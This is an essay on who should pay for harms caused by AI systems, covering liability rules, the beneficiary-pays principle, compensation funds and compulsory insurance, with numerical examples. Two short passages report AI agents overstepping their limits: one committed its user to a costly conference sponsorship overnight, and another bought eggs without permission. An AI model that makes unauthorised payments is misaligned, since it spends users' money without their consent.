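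When one party pays for harm that another can prevent, a contract between them may solve the problem. Suppose the product in the running example is a diagnostic model that 100 hospitals license, and the law makes the hospitals pay because they earn most of the money from it. Only the developer can install the $4 million safeguard, which would cut the hospitals' expected liability by $4.8 million a year, or $48,000 each. If each hospital paid the developer an extra $40,000, the payments would cover the safeguard's cost and every hospital would be better off.

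This works only if the hospitals can tell that the safeguard is effective. If they can't, they have no reason to pay extra for it. The developer then saves $4 million by leaving it out and owes the victims nothing.

In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested that when it is unclear who can prevent a harm most cheaply, the law should put the cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the party that turns out to be able to prevent it. This gives benefit-based attribution a better economic justification than it seems to have at first. A business that profits from an AI system usually has a contract with its supplier and can ask for tests, warranties or reimbursement, while an injured bystander cannot.

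### Four AI cases

The table compares the parties chosen under each approach in four common situations. The middle column uses the European experts' definition of an operator, although they would not have imposed strict liability in all four.

| Situation | Who benefits | Who controls the risk and benefits | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid AI agent | The user and the developer | Both, but often the developer has more control | Usually the developer |
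| A free open-weight model that a stranger fine-tunes | Mainly the stranger | The stranger | The stranger, or the developer before release |
| A hospital's diagnostic model | The hospital, the developer and the patients | The hospital and often the developer | The developer for flaws in the model, the hospital for misuse |
| A cloud host | The host, its customer and the customer's users | Usually the customer | Usually the customer or the developer |

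In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay that much, but he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Suppose the organisers had lost money by relying on the agent's promise. The agent was working for Heyneman, so the comparison with an employer suggests that he should pay. But the developer also benefits if it charges for the agent, and it could make the agent ask for confirmation before any large payment. Adding that step once takes far less effort than having every user stay awake to watch. If only the user pays, the developer's main reason to add it is to keep customers happy. The answer changes if the agent came with a spending limit and the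 user turned it off.

Yao would ask whether the user had authorised the harmful step, much as courts ask whether an employee was still doing the employer's work. An employee who was acting outside the job can be sued personally, but an AI agent has no money of its own. California's AB 316 prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability simply because it acted autonomously. Yao points out that the statute doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them.

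Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights for free, and a stranger fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. If the stranger is a company that sells a tutoring app, the company would usually pay whether liability follows benefit or the ability to prevent harm, because it collects the revenue and can test the app before children use it.

If the stranger strips out the safeguards and uses the model for fraud, the beneficiary is a criminal who may be impossible to find or unable to pay damages. The developer wouldn't count as a backend operator, because it doesn't provide continuous support. Yet it may have been the only party able to prevent the fraud at a reasonable cost, by checking before release how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Making only the beneficiary pay would give the developer a reason to release the weights instead of selling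 access, even if releasing them is more dangerous.

A court could count the developer's reputation or its sales of related services as benefits. But nearly everyone who publishes a model gains such benefits, so this would do little to identify who should pay. The new Product Liability Directive leaves a similar gap because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Fernandez wanted the AI Liability Directive to cover non-commercial open-source systems too. That would strengthen the incentive to test before release, but it could discourage releases that mostly benefit other people.

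When a hospital uses a diagnostic model, the hospital and the developer earn money, but the patient may gain the most from a correct diagnosis. Benefit alone therefore can't explain why an injured patient shouldn't bear the loss. Requiring that the liable party also control the system solves this problem, because the patient doesn't run it. Whether people who benefit without having control owe anything to other victims is a separate moral question.

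Whether the hospital or the developer should pay depends on what went wrong. If the model misses tumours in images from one brand of scanner, the developer can correct the flaw for every hospital at once. If a hospital uses a model on children after the developer has warned that it works only for adults, the hospital can prevent the harm by following the instructions. A rule that always makes the hospital pay works well for the second mistake, but for the first it relies on the hospital's contract to put pressure on the developer. Fernandez argues that developers often know more than operators about how a system was tested and what data it learned from. Developers also use disclaimers to shift liability to their business customers, which makes that pressure less reliable.

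The Parliament's draft suggests a sensible compromise for such cases. The hospital would pay the patient first, then recover money from the developer according to how much control each had. The patient wouldn't have to work out who caused the mistake, and the developer would still have a reason to prevent such mistakes. However, this adds a second legal dispute, and the developer has less reason to prevent mistakes if hospitals don't think that dispute is worth having.

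**A cloud host**, which rents out computing power, earns more when its customers' AI systems run more, including the systems that cause harm. It may also be the richest defendant. It resembles the Japanese car rental company, but a rental company can check each driver's licence, while a host may know very little about what its customers' models are doing. An ordinary host also wouldn't be a backend operator, because it doesn't define the AI system's features.

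If the host had to pay for every accident, it would raise its prices. Unless it could tell careful customers from careless ones, all customers would pay the same increase, and none would save money by installing safeguards. The host might inspect its customers more closely, which would be useful if it could spot dangerous systems cheaply.

Suppose someone warns the host that a customer's agent is attacking a hospital's network. The host can check the report and suspend the account within minutes, so it may become the cheapest cost avoider for any later damage. It earns the same fee from the customer before and after the warning, so the benefit it receives can't be the reason its liability should change.

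## Whether innocent beneficiaries owe anything

A diagnostic model that misses one patient's tumour may have found hundreds of others in time. The patients it helped had no control over the model and did nothing wrong, but they gained from its use. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from a wrong or a harm can owe something to its victims even if they are innocent. Philosophers developed the principle mainly in debates about colonialism, discrimination and climate change, where the people who did the harm are often dead or unable to pay. Victims of an AI company that goes bankrupt after an accident would face the same problem.

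### When the wrongdoer can't pay

In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Butt states the principle that people can acquire a duty to lessen or correct the effects of someone else's wrongdoing because they have benefited from it, even if they never chose the benefit. Butt doesn't think that every benefit creates such a duty. Butt's earlier *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) also sets two limits. The wrongdoer should normally pay first, and beneficiaries never have to pay so much that they end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

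Two more familiar principles are polluter-pays, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, and ability-to-pay, which makes whoever can best afford the cost pay. In one of Butt's examples, these two principles and beneficiary-pays would each make a different person pay. Four farmers live on an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D work five hours a day, enough to grow 200 each. D secretly tries to divert an underground river to water her own land, but she bungles it and the water goes to B. At harvest A has 700 kilos, B has 400, and C and D have nothing. D then dies, and C will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

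| Principle | Who should provide the 200 kilos |
|---|---|
| Polluter pays | D, who is dead |
| Ability to pay | A, who has the most to spare |
| Beneficiary pays | B, whose harvest doubled because of what D did |

Butt expects most people to choose B, because A worked for her surplus, whereas B's came from the same act that ruined C. In David Miller's theory, four connections can make someone responsible for helping a person in desperate need: having caused the need, being to blame for it, being able to help, and belonging to the same community. Butt adds benefit as a fifth but doesn't claim that it always outweighs the others.

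The example is unusually simple because B gained exactly what C needs. If most of the water had drained into the sea and B had gained only 20 kilos, B would owe 20 and C would still need the other 180 from A.

### Benefits from wrongs and benefits from harm

Butt's 2007 argument applies only to benefits from wrongdoing. A wider version covers benefits from any harmful activity. Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, argues that the states benefiting most from activities that cause climate change should bear the largest share of the cost of preventing it. Page considers two versions and prefers one based on unjust enrichment. Butt later suggested that people might also owe something when they gain from another person's bad luck, or from harm that nobody could have foreseen, but that this would need a separate justification.

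The two versions can produce very different bills. Suppose the company in the running example has a million customers. It skips the $4 million safeguard, passes the whole saving on to them, and goes bankrupt after the $60 million accident. If the company had done nothing wrong, each customer would have paid $4 more a year for the same product, so under the narrow version each owes at most $4 for each year without the safeguard. If the company had bought the safeguard and the accident had happened anyway, the customers would owe nothing, because they would not have gained from a wrong.

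The wider version compares the customers' position with a world where the product didn't exist. A chatbot user with a surplus of $30 a month gains $360 a year, more than enough to cover a $60 share of the loss. This version could compensate the victims in full, but its defenders have to explain why ordinary side benefits don't create debts too. Page (2024), in *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, borrows legal scholar Dennis Klimchuk's example of a person whose flat is warm because the downstairs neighbour keeps the heating on. The neighbour pays for the warmth, but the person upstairs owes nothing. Accident victims differ from the neighbour because they never chose to bear the loss. That is a reason for someone to compensate them, but it doesn't show that the product's users should do so rather than taxpayers.

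### What condemning a wrong commits people to

Butt's main argument for the narrow version has four steps:

1. People who condemn an act because of the harm it did believe that the harm should not have happened.
2. If they take this belief seriously, they will help undo the harm when they can do so without ending up worse off than if the act had never happened.
3. Beneficiaries can do this by handing over what they gained.
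4. Beneficiaries who keep the gain while the victim goes uncompensated therefore undermine their own condemnation.

In Butt's example, an enemy interferes with a will, so an estate that parents meant for their child goes to someone else. The new owner tells the child how much she regrets what happened, but keeps the estate. Butt thinks her regret is worse than empty because it is inconsistent with keeping the estate.

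The limit in the second step explains why the argument singles out beneficiaries. A bystander who gives money to the victim ends up worse off than if the wrong had never happened, but a beneficiary who gives up only the gain does not. This second step is the easiest to reject. Someone may sincerely believe that a theft should not have happened without accepting a personal duty to reverse its effects. In the will example, the duty seems obvious partly because the child has a strong claim to that estate. A person injured by an AI system has no similar claim to the $4 that each customer saved.

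### Using up a shared resource

Page starts instead from a shared resource, much as Gilboa and colleagues do with a stable climate. Page argues that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gas, and that some states and companies have grown rich by using far more than their share. Part of their profit therefore came at the expense of people who were left with less. Page credits David Heyd with a version of this argument and accepts it as a moral case for giving up profits, but not as a claim that courts could enforce under existing private law.

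Under this argument, only beneficiaries who used more than a fair share would have to pay, because the others took nothing from anyone else. The argument is hard to apply to a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian, since safety is not a common stock that people can divide into equal shares. It fits public trust in recordings better, but it is unclear what a fair share of that trust would be.

### Keeping a wrong going

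Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, deny that benefit creates a duty by itself. They imagine that Bill takes refuge in a café after a terrorist bombing, meets Susan there, and later makes a fortune in business with her. Bill and Susan would not have met without the bomb, but it seems far-fetched that they owe the injured more than other rich people do. If Bill instead steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, Susan clearly has to return it.

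Barry and Wiens explain the difference by the effect of keeping the gain. People have a strict duty not to contribute to wrongful harm, and keeping a benefit can contribute by making the harm last. This happens when the beneficiary holds something to which the victim has a claim, like the car or money from its sale, or when the beneficiary gained through a practice or institution that violates the victim's claims against it. In both cases, the duty lasts only while the victim's claim remains unresolved.

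A law firm that systematically disadvantages women in promotions illustrates the second kind. No woman can claim that a particular senior job was hers, so the men who got the jobs aren't holding anyone's property. But they gained from a practice that wronged their female colleagues, and Barry and Wiens think the men owe those women help in putting things right. If the women sue, receive full compensation and get the practice changed, the men may keep their jobs. Similarly, Susan may keep money from the sale of John's car once Bill has compensated him.

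*The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) also argues that a strong duty to give up gains requires something besides the benefit. Barry and Wiens usefully specify what else is required, but much of the disagreement then shifts to whether that requirement is met. They discuss a company that buys and closes a competitor, after which a third company gains the customers. Whether the third company owes anything depends on whether the takeover violated a claim held by consumers or the closed firm's employees, which people may dispute just as much.

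### Receiving is not doing

Robert Fullinwider objected to the principle long before Butt defended it. In Fullinwider's example, a man pays in advance to have his driveway repaved, but an enemy swaps the instructions, so the workers pave his neighbour's driveway. Fullinwider thinks paying would be generous of the neighbour but not a duty, because the neighbour never asked for the work.

Butt replies that the example seems persuasive because it offers only two choices, paying everything or nothing. Suppose the work cost £500 and the neighbour would have been willing to pay £200 for it. Charging £500 would make the neighbour a second victim. A payment of £200 would leave the neighbour no worse off than before the mix-up and cover part of the other man's loss.

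A later example is more favourable to Butt's side. A woman pays £1,000 to have her hedge cut into the shape of a peacock, and an enemy redirects the gardener to the hedge next door. The owner of that hedge had written to the gardener to order the same peacock for £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted, answers the door with an envelope of cash for the gardener, and finds his neighbour there instead. Butt reports that audiences still divide sharply over whether he must hand her the envelope.

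Butt replies to remaining skeptics that the owner didn't choose to receive the peacock but does choose to keep the money. Thomas Pogge had similarly argued that people have a duty not to profit from injustice, comparable to their duty not to contribute to it. Anwander (2005), in *Contributing and benefiting*, accepts the duty not to contribute but disputes the duty not to benefit. If Anwander is right, customers of a careless AI company don't mistreat anyone merely by paying a low price.

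### Benefits that people can't refuse

The title of Butt's 2014 article comes from the philosopher David Hume, who refused to pay for repairs a contractor had made to his house without his consent. Hume warned that tradesmen could otherwise go around Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and sending out bills. Butt agrees that the law shouldn't allow this, but a contractor who chooses to do unrequested work has a weaker claim than a victim who never agreed to any loss.

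It is harder to decide how much an unrequested benefit is worth to someone. The owner of the new driveway could say he preferred the old one, and a court could not easily prove him wrong. Butt therefore doubts that the principle would make a good law for individuals and treats it mainly as one for people to apply to themselves. Gains to companies and nations are easier to assess because they are more often financial.

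People may also have spent the gain before they learn where it came from. Barry and Wiens imagine that the owner had saved $2,000 for the driveway, believed a note saying the work was a gift from a friend, and spent the money on a holiday. They still think he owes something, perhaps what he would have paid for the holiday if he had also had to pay for the driveway. That figure is even harder to verify than the value of the driveway.

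Butt separates whether people have a duty from whether anyone may force them to perform it. Someone who could save a drowning child by reaching out of a deckchair deserves blame for not doing so, even if no law requires it. A person can therefore accept the beneficiary-pays principle without wanting it to become a liability rule.

### Is it only about luck?

Critics including Carl Knight and Robert Huseby accept that beneficiaries should often help victims, but argue that this is because lucky people should help unlucky ones, and who gains and who loses from a stranger's wrong is a matter of luck. On this view, B should help C because B had a good year and C had a bad one, and B would owe just as much to a farmer whose crop had failed naturally. Barry and Wiens object that this can't explain why Susan owes the value of the car to John in particular. It would also make Bill and Susan's lucky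 meeting a reason to give money to anyone with bad luck.

Four online experiments have tested this disagreement on small groups of Americans. In each, a character named Walter innocently receives $10,000 because of an injustice, and the people responsible can't be found. Participants divided the money between Walter and several other people who were equally badly off.

| Experiment | Participants | Average for the victim of that injustice | Average for the others in need | Share who gave that victim the most among those in need |
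|---|---|---|---|---|
| One victim, one unlucky person | 47 | $4,591 | $2,384 | 64% |
| One victim, one victim of an unrelated injustice | 48 | $4,902 | $2,299 | 71% |
| Both kinds of victim and an unlucky person, after a stranger has fully compensated them | 42 | $3,155 | $1,533 for the other victim, $1,486 for the unlucky person | 50% |
| The same, but they no longer mind what happened | 47 | $3,038 | $1,643 for the other victim, $1,174 for the unlucky person | 32% |

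The first two results count against the idea that people see only good and bad luck. Most participants thought Walter owed more to the victim of the injustice that had enriched him than to someone else in equal need. In the last two experiments, participants disagreed about whether the victim should still take priority after full compensation; Barry and Wiens would say no.

The experiments can't settle whether Walter owes anything, because in the story he believed he should give some of the money away. The story also didn't include what the injustice was. Participants who imagined that Walter had received the victim's own money may have been thinking of a case like the stolen car, although few of them gave the victim all of it.

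### "If I don't, someone else will"

An investor in a careless AI company might argue that another investor would have supplied the money, so refusing would have protected nobody. *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* (Rendall 2015) considers the same excuse from countries that say others will burn whatever fuel they leave unburnt. It uses Bernard Williams's story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably make faster progress.

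Rendall concedes that George might be justified in accepting the job, since refusing would save no one. But his salary would still come from an injustice to the weapons' victims, and Rendall argues that he would be wrong to keep all of it. Barry and Wiens take a similar view of a firm that wins a government contract after someone else bribes an official. They think the firm should at least agree to a new bidding process, even if it would have won without the bribe.

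Rendall thinks the best way for rich countries to compensate is to act vigorously against climate change. By the same reasoning, investors who profited from a careless developer could put their gains into safety research. That would be more useful than paying victims if the main danger is still to come, but it would do nothing for people who have already been hurt.

A different objection applies to harms that happened long ago. Without the coal and oil that earlier generations burned, different couples would have met and almost nobody alive today would exist, so it is hard to say that past emissions made today's people better off than they would otherwise have been. Rendall responds by looking at present shares. If someone takes too much pie, the next person at the table gets too little, whoever that person turns out to be. AI customers can't use this objection yet, because someone who saved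 $4 on last year's subscription would have existed anyway.

### Users, investors, buyers and states

Butt, Page, and Barry and Wiens were not writing about AI. Among the AI proposals discussed earlier, Gordon-Tapiero's use of unjust enrichment against makers of deepfake tools comes closest to their principle, and it is partly meant to make those tools safer. But it targets developers that chose to leave out safeguards, who are not innocent. The European experts who wanted to hold operators liable required control as well as benefit. Applying the principle to people who merely gain from AI requires deciding how much of their gain comes from a wrong.

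Most users gain little from the developer's carelessness. The patients whose tumours the diagnostic model found would still have been diagnosed if the developer had fixed the flaw that harmed someone else. They gained nothing from the carelessness, so under the narrow version they owe nothing. Under the wider version, their gain from the model may be their lives, so the rule that nobody has to pay more than they gained would hardly limit what they owe.

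Customers who paid $4 less because the company skipped its safeguard gained from the wrong. Barry and Wiens discuss a similar case of Pogge's, in which people in rich countries buy clothes cheaply because the workers who made them had low pay and dangerous conditions. They think the buyers owe the workers something, even if the buyers couldn't have known about the conditions, because the low price came from a labour market that violated the workers' claims. Buyers can meet this duty by compensating the workers or pressing for reform. If people have a claim to be protected from careless AI companies, the customers are in much the same position as the clothes buyers. A rival company that gains customers after the accident is more like the tennis player Steffi Graf, who benefited in 1993 when a man stabbed Monica Seles to help Graf regain the top ranking. Barry and Wiens doubt that Graf owed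 Seles more than other players did.

**Shareholders** gain if the company keeps the $4 million instead of cutting its price. Suppose investors don't know about the missing safeguard and value the company at 20 times its annual profit. The saving then adds $80 million to its value, or $1 a share if there are 80 million shares. People who sell before the accident keep that dollar. Their buyers pay an extra dollar a share and lose it when the truth comes out, so they never benefit. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, the former shareholders would therefore owe the money, and victims would have to trace them through the company's records and the stock market. Large early investors are easier to find, but those with seats on the board may not be innocent.

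A firm that buys AI-made work may gain much less from a developer's wrong than it saves by using AI. Suppose a developer trains an image model on the photo archive without paying the $2 million licence fee, then sells 10 million pictures and passes the whole saving on to buyers. A publisher that buys 1,000 of them saves $100,000 compared with hiring illustrators. With a licensed model, each picture would have cost 20 cents more, so the publisher gained only $200 from the wrong. It might owe that $200 to the archive's owner if the developer couldn't pay. Whether it owes the illustrators anything for their lost work depends on whether they had a claim not to lose it, a question Barry and Wiens leave open in their takeover case.

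States also gain, through taxes. If the company keeps the $4 million saving and pays tax at 25%, its government collects an extra $1 million. This leaves $3 million for shareholders, so including the state divides the gain among more beneficiaries but doesn't increase it. Even if the beneficiaries gave up the full $4 million they gained from the missing safeguard in the year of the accident, the victims, who lost $60 million, would still be $56 million short. The principle matters most when the company pays its taxes in one country and its victims live in another. The first government might otherwise think that the accident is not its concern, while the second may have received no tax from the company.

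The gap would be smaller if the company had skipped the safeguard for many years. It would also be smaller if releasing the product at all had been wrong, because everything customers gained from it would then count. Otherwise, somebody has to cover the rest for a different reason. A government might do so because it can afford to, or because it failed to require the safeguard. Butt treats whether a state may tax beneficiaries to compensate victims as a separate question from what each beneficiary owes, because a state can also aim at a fairer distribution overall.

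### Whether paying would make AI safer

Most beneficiaries can't install a safeguard, so charging them doesn't directly make anyone more careful. It could do so indirectly if they had a reason to choose careful companies. Suppose two AI companies sell the same product to a million customers each. One buys the $4 million safeguard and charges each customer $4 more. The table shows what a customer of each company can expect to pay towards accidents in a year if neither company could cover the cost of an accident itself.

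| What customers owe after an accident | With the careless company | With the careful company | Cheaper choice, including the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | Careless, by $4 |
| The $4 they gained from the wrong | $0.40 | $0 | Careless, by $3.60 |
| An equal share of all accidents at both companies | $3.60 | $3.60 | Careless, by $4 |
| An equal share of accidents at their own company | $6 | $1.20 | Careful, by $0.80 |

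Butt's version, in the second row, fails like the other rules that take only the gain, because customers keep the $4 in the nine years out of ten when nothing happens. A common charge on all AI users doesn't help either, because it costs the same whichever company they choose. Only the last rule makes the careful company cheaper, by charging people for harm rather than for what they gained.

Even then, customers would have to know how likely an accident is at each company, how large the loss could be, and whether the safeguard works. They would also have to believe that someone would actually bill them. Few people would look into all this to save 80 cents. A business that buys the product for 10,000 employees would save $8,000 a year by choosing the careful company, which might pay for a short review but not a thorough audit.

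Accident records would be a poor substitute. With a 10% chance of an accident each year, the careless company has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 90% for the careful company. Many careless companies would have clean records, and an AI model rarely stays on the market for five years. Customers would learn more from independent inspections, especially if inspectors also recorded failures that nearly caused an accident.

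Investors have more at stake, but still little reason to press for the safeguard. An investor who owned 1% of the company and had to cover 1% of its accident losses would save $48,000 a year in expected losses if the company bought the safeguard, but would bear $40,000 of its cost, for a net gain of $8,000. Shareholders also normally can't lose more than they invested, so a law would have to change that first. A government is better placed than either group because it can require the safeguard. But if it had to give up only the extra $1 million in tax after an accident, it would expect to pay $100,000 and keep the rest.

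A duty to refuse the benefit could do more for safety than a duty to hand it over later. Barry and Wiens argue that people who learn of a wrong before they receive the benefit should normally refuse it, even if refusing leaves them significantly worse off. If a hospital learns before signing a contract that its supplier skipped safety tests, it can still buy from someone else. If enough customers did that, the supplier would lose the sales that made skipping the tests worthwhile, whether or not an accident happened.

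## Levies, funds and harms too large to pay for

Some accidents would cost far more than the company that caused them could pay. A government can partly solve this by collecting money from an industry, or from its customers, before anything goes wrong. That helps victims, but it makes companies more careful only if careful companies pay less.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call people and companies judgment-proof if they can't pay the full sum a court could award. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that judgment-proof parties treat any liability above the value of their assets as equal to those assets.

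Suppose an AI company worth $5 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the company would spend at most $25 million a year on it, because its own expected loss would fall by only that much.

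Under negligence, the company would pay up to $50 million for the safeguard, because taking due care ends its liability instead of halving it. It would therefore buy a $40 million safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability, and it wouldn't buy a $100 million safeguard under either rule. Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence but doesn't go away.

Shavell models care as effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. If a strictly liable company went bankrupt, it would lose the money it spent on a safeguard anyway, so the safeguard is slightly cheaper. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy, the discount is about 1%, which is too small to change the result of the example.

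Taking the company's gain doesn't get around the limit. If a court took only the $40 million the company saved by skipping the safeguard, the expected payment would be $400,000, because the chance of an accident is 1%. Cooter and Porat suggest dividing the saving by that chance, which raises the award to $4 billion, an amount the company could just about pay. For the $100 million safeguard, the award would be $10 billion, twice what the company is worth.

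One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to other parties, such as a parent company. This resembles benefit-based attribution, since a parent company usually profits from its subsidiary. But Shavell expects the extension to reduce risk only to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

### Collecting in advance

A levy can put money aside while the company still exists. The company in the running example earns $100 million a year, so a 6% levy on earnings would raise $6 million, which equals the expected harm if the company skips its $4 million safeguard. The table compares this levy with two other charges, each replacing the company's liability.

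| What the company pays each year | Total without the safeguard | Total with the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million either way | $6 million | $10 million | No |
| $6 million, falling to $1.2 million with the safeguard | $6 million | $5.2 million | Yes |
| An equal share of the expected harm from ten such companies, if the other nine skip the safeguard | $6 million | $9.5 million | No |

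The first levy raises money without rewarding care. The second depends on the risk, so it leads the company to buy the safeguard. The company earns the same $100 million from its product with or without the safeguard, so a charge based only on benefit would be the same either way.

In the third row, the safeguard reduces the group's expected bill by $4.8 million, but nine-tenths of that saving goes to the other companies. All the companies would be better off if they agreed to buy safeguards, since each would then spend $5.2 million instead of $6 million. When companies share the bill, each has less reason to be careful and more reason to watch its competitors.

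A levy on earnings also does little to control activity levels. If the product earned only $5 million, the levy would be $300,000, and the company would keep selling it even though it causes more harm than it is worth.

The fund may also need money it hasn't collected yet. Six million dollars a year would pay for one $60 million accident every ten years, but the accident could come in the first year. A levy of $500 million a year would take a century to raise enough for the $50 billion catastrophe. A fund for harms that large has to borrow, or collect more afterwards.

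### Vaccines, oil and nuclear power

The United States has tried several versions of this, including the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people injured by common vaccines without making them prove fault. It has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025). Manufacturers fund it through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25.

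Congress originally set a separate rate for each vaccine, including $4.44 for that shot and 29 cents for polio, and replaced these with the flat rate in 1997. Neither system charged a manufacturer less for making its own version safer. The Food and Drug Administration oversees safety instead, by licensing vaccines and inspecting the factories.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has drawn much of its money from a tax on oil, which was nine cents a barrel in 2025. It pays for damage when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that party. Haykel argues that this preserves some deterrence, because a company that spills oil may still have to pay. But the fund can't recover anything from a company with no assets, so the judgment-proof problem remains even though victims get paid. The fund's effect on safety, if any, is also hard to isolate, because the 1990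 law that brought it into use required new tankers to have double hulls.

Nuclear power has the most elaborate arrangement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an accident into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the country's nuclear operators share up to about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. Operators owe the second layer only after an accident whose cost exceeds the first, so lawyers call their payments retrospective premiums. A careful operator could owe more than $100 million per reactor because of someone else's mistake.

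This gives operators the same reason to watch one another that the ten AI companies in the table have, and operators do watch one another. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case, when a utility did not heed its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Commentators have found the institute very effective.

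The shared premiums probably don't fully explain the institute's success. Congress introduced them in 1975, but the industry founded the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Trout also attributes its success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation.

The nuclear system also included a fee that worked more like the flat levy. The government charged each plant for indemnifying it, at a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that this could not have encouraged operators to take any care beyond building smaller plants.

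### Funds and compulsory insurance for AI

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose "AI guarantee schemes", inspired by those that protect customers when a financial institution fails. The schemes would compensate people who have little chance of getting compensation through the courts, because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because suing would cost too much. The AI industry would pay for at least part of the schemes.

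Haykel suggests starting with a narrow field, such as AI agents that make unauthorised payments. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. Few people would sue over that, but a fund could repay it quickly. The fund would need data on how often such mistakes happen before it could set its charges, and Haykel would have the government collect reports of them.

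Membership in such a fund would probably have to be compulsory. In the running example, a company that has bought the safeguard would pay $6 million to cover $1.2 million of expected harm. It would leave if it could, and the careless companies would remain. Haykel also warns that companies may spend less on safety once they know a common fund will pay.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could make the public bear AI's losses while companies keep the profits. It reports that few scholars want the state to pay for everything unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours a government backstop for AI modelled on the one for nuclear power, with private companies covering the first layers of risk. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency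 and premiums.

Insurance is the obvious way to make charges follow risk. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI. In a talk at the Berkman Klein Center, Weil proposed requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

If the $5 billion company had to insure against the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million a year without the safeguard and $250 million with it. The company would then buy the $100 million safeguard that it skipped under both liability rules. But Shavell shows that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and the company no longer risks even its own $5 billion, so compulsory insurance would make it less careful than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum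 asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can wrongly keep out companies with few assets.

Trout is optimistic that insurers could assess the risk of an AI catastrophe. With so few past accidents to learn from, they would have to study how one might happen and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants. Insurance could also correct for overconfidence, since the developers that get furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the risks. These predictions draw on nuclear power, where plants run for decades, but AI insurers would have to assess new models every few months.

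Trout would also cap developers' liability to keep premiums affordable, arguing that a cap far above $200 billion would discourage development without making anyone more careful. Weil objects that a cap like the nuclear industry's makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what companies pay, so a higher cap backed by compulsory insurance would be an improvement. Trout is right about the $5 billion company, provided its insurer can observe its safeguards.

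*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for risks that no insurer would take. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey in which experts estimate the chance of various disasters. The survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, a technique meant to encourage honesty. Developers would also answer the survey, but the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

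Trout recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If the experts estimated only the average risk at each level of computing power, two developers at the same level would pay the same fee, and neither would save money by installing a safeguard. To reward safeguards, the experts would have to assess each developer separately. Some of the money would go to safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers support. This would help because liability gives companies too little reason to fund such research, since a company that pays for it shares the benefits with its competitors.

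### Plans that only share wealth

Other proposals would collect money from AI companies whether or not their systems cause accidents. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away a share of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year. Even the total revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI is far below it, so neither would owe anything.

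Newer plans would start collecting money sooner. In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested taxing land and taxing large American companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, with the proceeds of both taxes going to all adult citizens. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, floated a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, which the government would redistribute.

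| Scheme | What decides the charge | What the money is for | Does a safeguard reduce the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine tax | Doses sold and diseases prevented | Injured people | No |
| Oil spill tax | Barrels of oil | Clean-up and damage | No, but the spiller may have to repay the fund |
| Shared nuclear premiums | Accidents anywhere in the industry | Accident victims | Only by making an accident less likely |
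| AI guarantee schemes | Depends on the design | Victims who can't realistically sue | Depends on the design |
| Compulsory AI insurance | The insurer's estimate of the risk | Accident victims | Yes, if the insurer can observe it |
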